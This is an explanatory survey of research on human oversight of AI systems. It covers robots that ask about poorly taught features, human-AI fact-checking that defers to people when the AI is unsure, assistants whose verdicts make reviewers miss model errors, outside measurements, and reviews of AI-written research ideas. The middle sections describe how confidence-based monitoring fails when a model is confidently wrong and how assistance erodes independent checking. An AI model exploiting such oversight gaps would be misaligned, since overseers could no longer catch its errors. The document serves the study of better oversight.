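In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) look for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. They compare this variation with simulations in which a demonstrator either did or didn't attend to the feature. The robot then displays a message such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for new demonstrations. It learns about the named feature mostly from the new demonstrations, and about the other features from the original ones.

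Twelve people tried three versions of the request with a real robot arm. The table shows how their new demonstrations changed the quality of the robot's preferred routes, where a change of 1 equals the difference between the worst and best available routes.

| Before giving new demonstrations, people | Average change |
|---|---|
| Received no guidance | −0.018 |
| Watched the robot's current attempt | −0.016 |
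| Read a message naming the feature | +0.021 |

The improvement was small and depended on the weighting. Without the weighting, demonstrations given after the message also made the robot's choices slightly worse (−0.017). When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. The message therefore seems to have helped mostly by giving the robot a reason to interpret the new demonstrations differently. The message always named the right feature, so this study didn't test the robot's diagnosis.

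Demonstrations are tiring, so the same team replaced them with preference comparisons in a second paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026). The robot discards what the demonstrations implied about the poorly taught feature and keeps what they showed about the other features. It then tends to ask about pairs of routes that differ in the poorly taught one. In simulations, this improved on the standard method by an average of 13.0 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten.

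In a study with 12 people, choosing questions this way and naming the feature each improved the learned reward, and they worked better together (p = 0.002 for the interaction). People rated the physical demand at 3.8 on a standard workload questionnaire, while a different group had rated demonstrations at 31.7. In simulations with one poorly taught feature, however, naming the feature helped for the first few questions, but the learned reward then got worse. People who attend only to the laptop don't show how to weigh it against everything else.

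Both methods assume someone has already supplied a list of candidate features. In the first paper, GPT-5.2 removed distractors from a longer list by judging which features a typical person would consider necessary. If the list omits a feature, or the language model removes it, the robot will never ask about it. GPT-5.2 is especially likely to remove a feature that most people overlook.

### Combining people with an AI fact-checker

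An evaluator may be able to detect an error but need help finding the evidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users. People and an AI fact-checker with a search engine judged whether each sentence was accurate. The AI judged each sentence 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence as the share of valid attempts that agreed with the majority.

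The AI was right 87.7 per cent of the time, individual people 75.1 per cent, and a majority vote of people 80.6 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI 60.5 per cent. Using people's answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. The researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but the combination was also more accurate than the AI alone at a range of other cut-offs.

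They then tried nine kinds of assistance, each with a separate group of about 70 people. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences for three of the nine kinds.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than with no assistance |
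| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than with no assistance |

People also over-relied on the AI when they saw its verdict and confidence without the reasoning. The verdict alone did not cause significant over-reliance. Showing two opposing arguments neither misled people nor helped them. Evidence without a verdict was the only format that helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

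When a larger group used this format, combining their majority votes with the AI's ratings was 91.3 per cent accurate. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, practised people working without assistance reached 90.3 per cent when their judgements were combined with the AI's. Evidence no longer helped them significantly, and showing them verdicts and confidence made them less accurate.

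This approach takes fairly little human effort because people check only about 15 per cent of the sentences. It assumes that the AI is less confident when it is wrong, but a blind spot can make that assumption false. A self-driving car that can't distinguish ambulances from vans will be as confident when it passes an ambulance as when it passes a van, so no person will review the scene.

### When the assistant has the same gap

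An assistant can also make people less likely to notice what it misses. Suppose a reviewer has a short time to check each clip of a car driving, and an assistant lists the car's speed, lane position and distance from the vehicle in front. The reviewer may spend all that time on the list and miss an ambulance that isn't on it, but that they might otherwise have noticed.

Overall accuracy can rise even as this happens. Without the assistant, the reviewer might catch 10 of the 50 ambulances in 1,000 clips and wrongly object to 50 ordinary clips, which makes 910 judgements correct. With the assistant, they might catch only 5 ambulances but wrongly object to just 20 ordinary clips. That makes 935 judgements correct, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would keep the assistant.

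Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a similar pattern in 3,957 questions on subjects such as unsafe robot plans, deception and factual accuracy. One assistant, based on Anthropic's Sonnet, offered up to three possible answers with reasons. The other, based on Gemini, split each question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. The table shows the accuracy of the most common answer among three people.

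| | All questions | Questions the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 62.5% | 36.7% (Sonnet), 36.2% (Gemini) |
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% |

The assistants barely changed overall accuracy, but people corrected far fewer of the models' errors. The researchers tried to prevent over-reliance by shuffling Sonnet's answers and hiding its confidence. Even so, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another on the list was right, people chose the right one only 11 per cent of the time on one dataset and 16 per cent on another. On questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96 per cent of the smaller answers, so people were mostly reviewing its work. These comparisons are observational, so the assistance may not have caused the whole decline in corrections.

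On 12.7 per cent of the 3,957 questions, people without assistance were right and Sonnet was wrong. If developers had always known which to trust, accuracy would have been 78.0 per cent, compared with 65.3 per cent for Sonnet alone. But none of the methods for choosing between them helped reliably. Even the best rules averaged 0.3 percentage points below whichever of the two was more accurate. The models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well, scoring 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

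Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before they see any advice. This takes extra time, but it preserves whatever they noticed independently. Showing evidence without a verdict is also promising, provided the assistant looks for the right evidence. For example, if it never searches for drug interactions, its quotations could all be accurate and still lead a reader to overlook a dangerous interaction.

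### Measurements from outside

When neither the evaluator nor the policy can detect a feature, information about it has to come from something that doesn't depend on what either can detect. The table compares five possible sources.

| Source | Main cost | What it assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying the work out, such as running a program against tests | Writing the tests and running them | The tests depend on the missing feature | The people who wrote the tests overlooked the same case |
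| An instrument, such as a siren detector or scales for weighing tablets | Equipment and calibration | The reading changes with the feature | The siren is off, or both tablets weigh the same |
| A later outcome, such as an ambulance's arrival time | Delay, and tracing the outcome to a decision | Someone records the outcome and can link it to its cause | The harm is rare or has many other possible causes |
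| People with different experience, such as ambulance crews or pharmacists | Finding and paying them | They notice what the usual evaluators miss | Developers ask the wrong people or let a majority outvote them |
| Deliberately varied cases, such as footage with an ambulance edited in | Making the cases and working out the right answers | Someone already suspects that the feature matters | Nobody has thought of it |

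Edited footage works because the developers put the ambulance in it, so they know the right answer even if the evaluators don't. Choosing an instrument also usually requires some idea of what to measure, but outcomes and complaints can reveal a problem that nobody thought to look for. For example, an ambulance crew might report that a car blocked the road, and developers could then edit ambulances into other scenes to find out how widespread the problem is.

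### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

A proposal for an experiment doesn't show whether the method will work. The person or model that wrote it doesn't know yet, and neither do the experts who review it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) measured how much reviewers' scores changed once someone had run the experiments.

The ideas came from an earlier study by the same group, in which experts scored research proposals without knowing who had written them. The proposals covered seven topics in language model research, including factuality, coding and safety. For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out an idea randomly assigned from their preferred topics. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper. They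 could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method.

Fifty-eight experts then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Each project received four or five reviews. The table shows the average scores out of 10 before and after the experiments.

| | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | 5.8 → 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
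| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 5.4 → 3.4 |

Before the experiments, the AI's ideas scored significantly higher than the human ones on all four measures. Afterwards they scored lower on all four, but those differences weren't significant when the researchers counted each idea once. The clearest finding is that the AI's ideas lost significantly more points than the human ones on every measure (p between 0.001 and 0.025). In most cases, scores before and after were only weakly correlated. Among the AI's ideas, those the first reviewers found more exciting tended to excite the later reviewers less.

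Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the drop. Reviewers gave the two groups almost identical scores for following the original idea (6.5 and 6.4 out of 10) and for code quality (3.6 out of 5 for both). The researchers did spend less time on the AI's ideas, an average of 94 hours against 113 on the human ones.

The second set of reviewers also read more, including a full paper, and Si and colleagues found that they considered a wider range of factors. This may be why the AI ideas' novelty scores fell, since an experiment doesn't make an idea less original. But the format changed for the human ideas too, and their scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness stayed almost the same, so the original reviewers had overrated something specific to the AI's proposals. The study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model, so it is better evidence about judging proposals than about the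 quality of current models' ideas.

This kind of check is expensive. The 43 projects took about 4,400 hours of work. At the study's rates, fees for the researchers and reviewers came to roughly $120,000, or about $2,900 per idea, before computing costs. The check could also wrongly reject an idea that needs years of development, since the experiments last only a few months. People still gave the final scores, so a weakness that the experiments didn't expose and the reviewers didn't notice would have stayed hidden.

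A cheaper way to check research ideas is to wait and see what other scientists publish. *HindSight* (2026) scores AI-generated ideas by how well they anticipate later research. Language models acting as judges tended to favour ambitious, broadly stated ideas that rarely matched anything later published, and the ideas they rated as more novel tended to match less well. However, the paper acknowledges that this measure may undervalue an idea that opens a completely new direction. If a whole field overlooks something important, an idea that addresses it will match little of the field's later work and score poorly.
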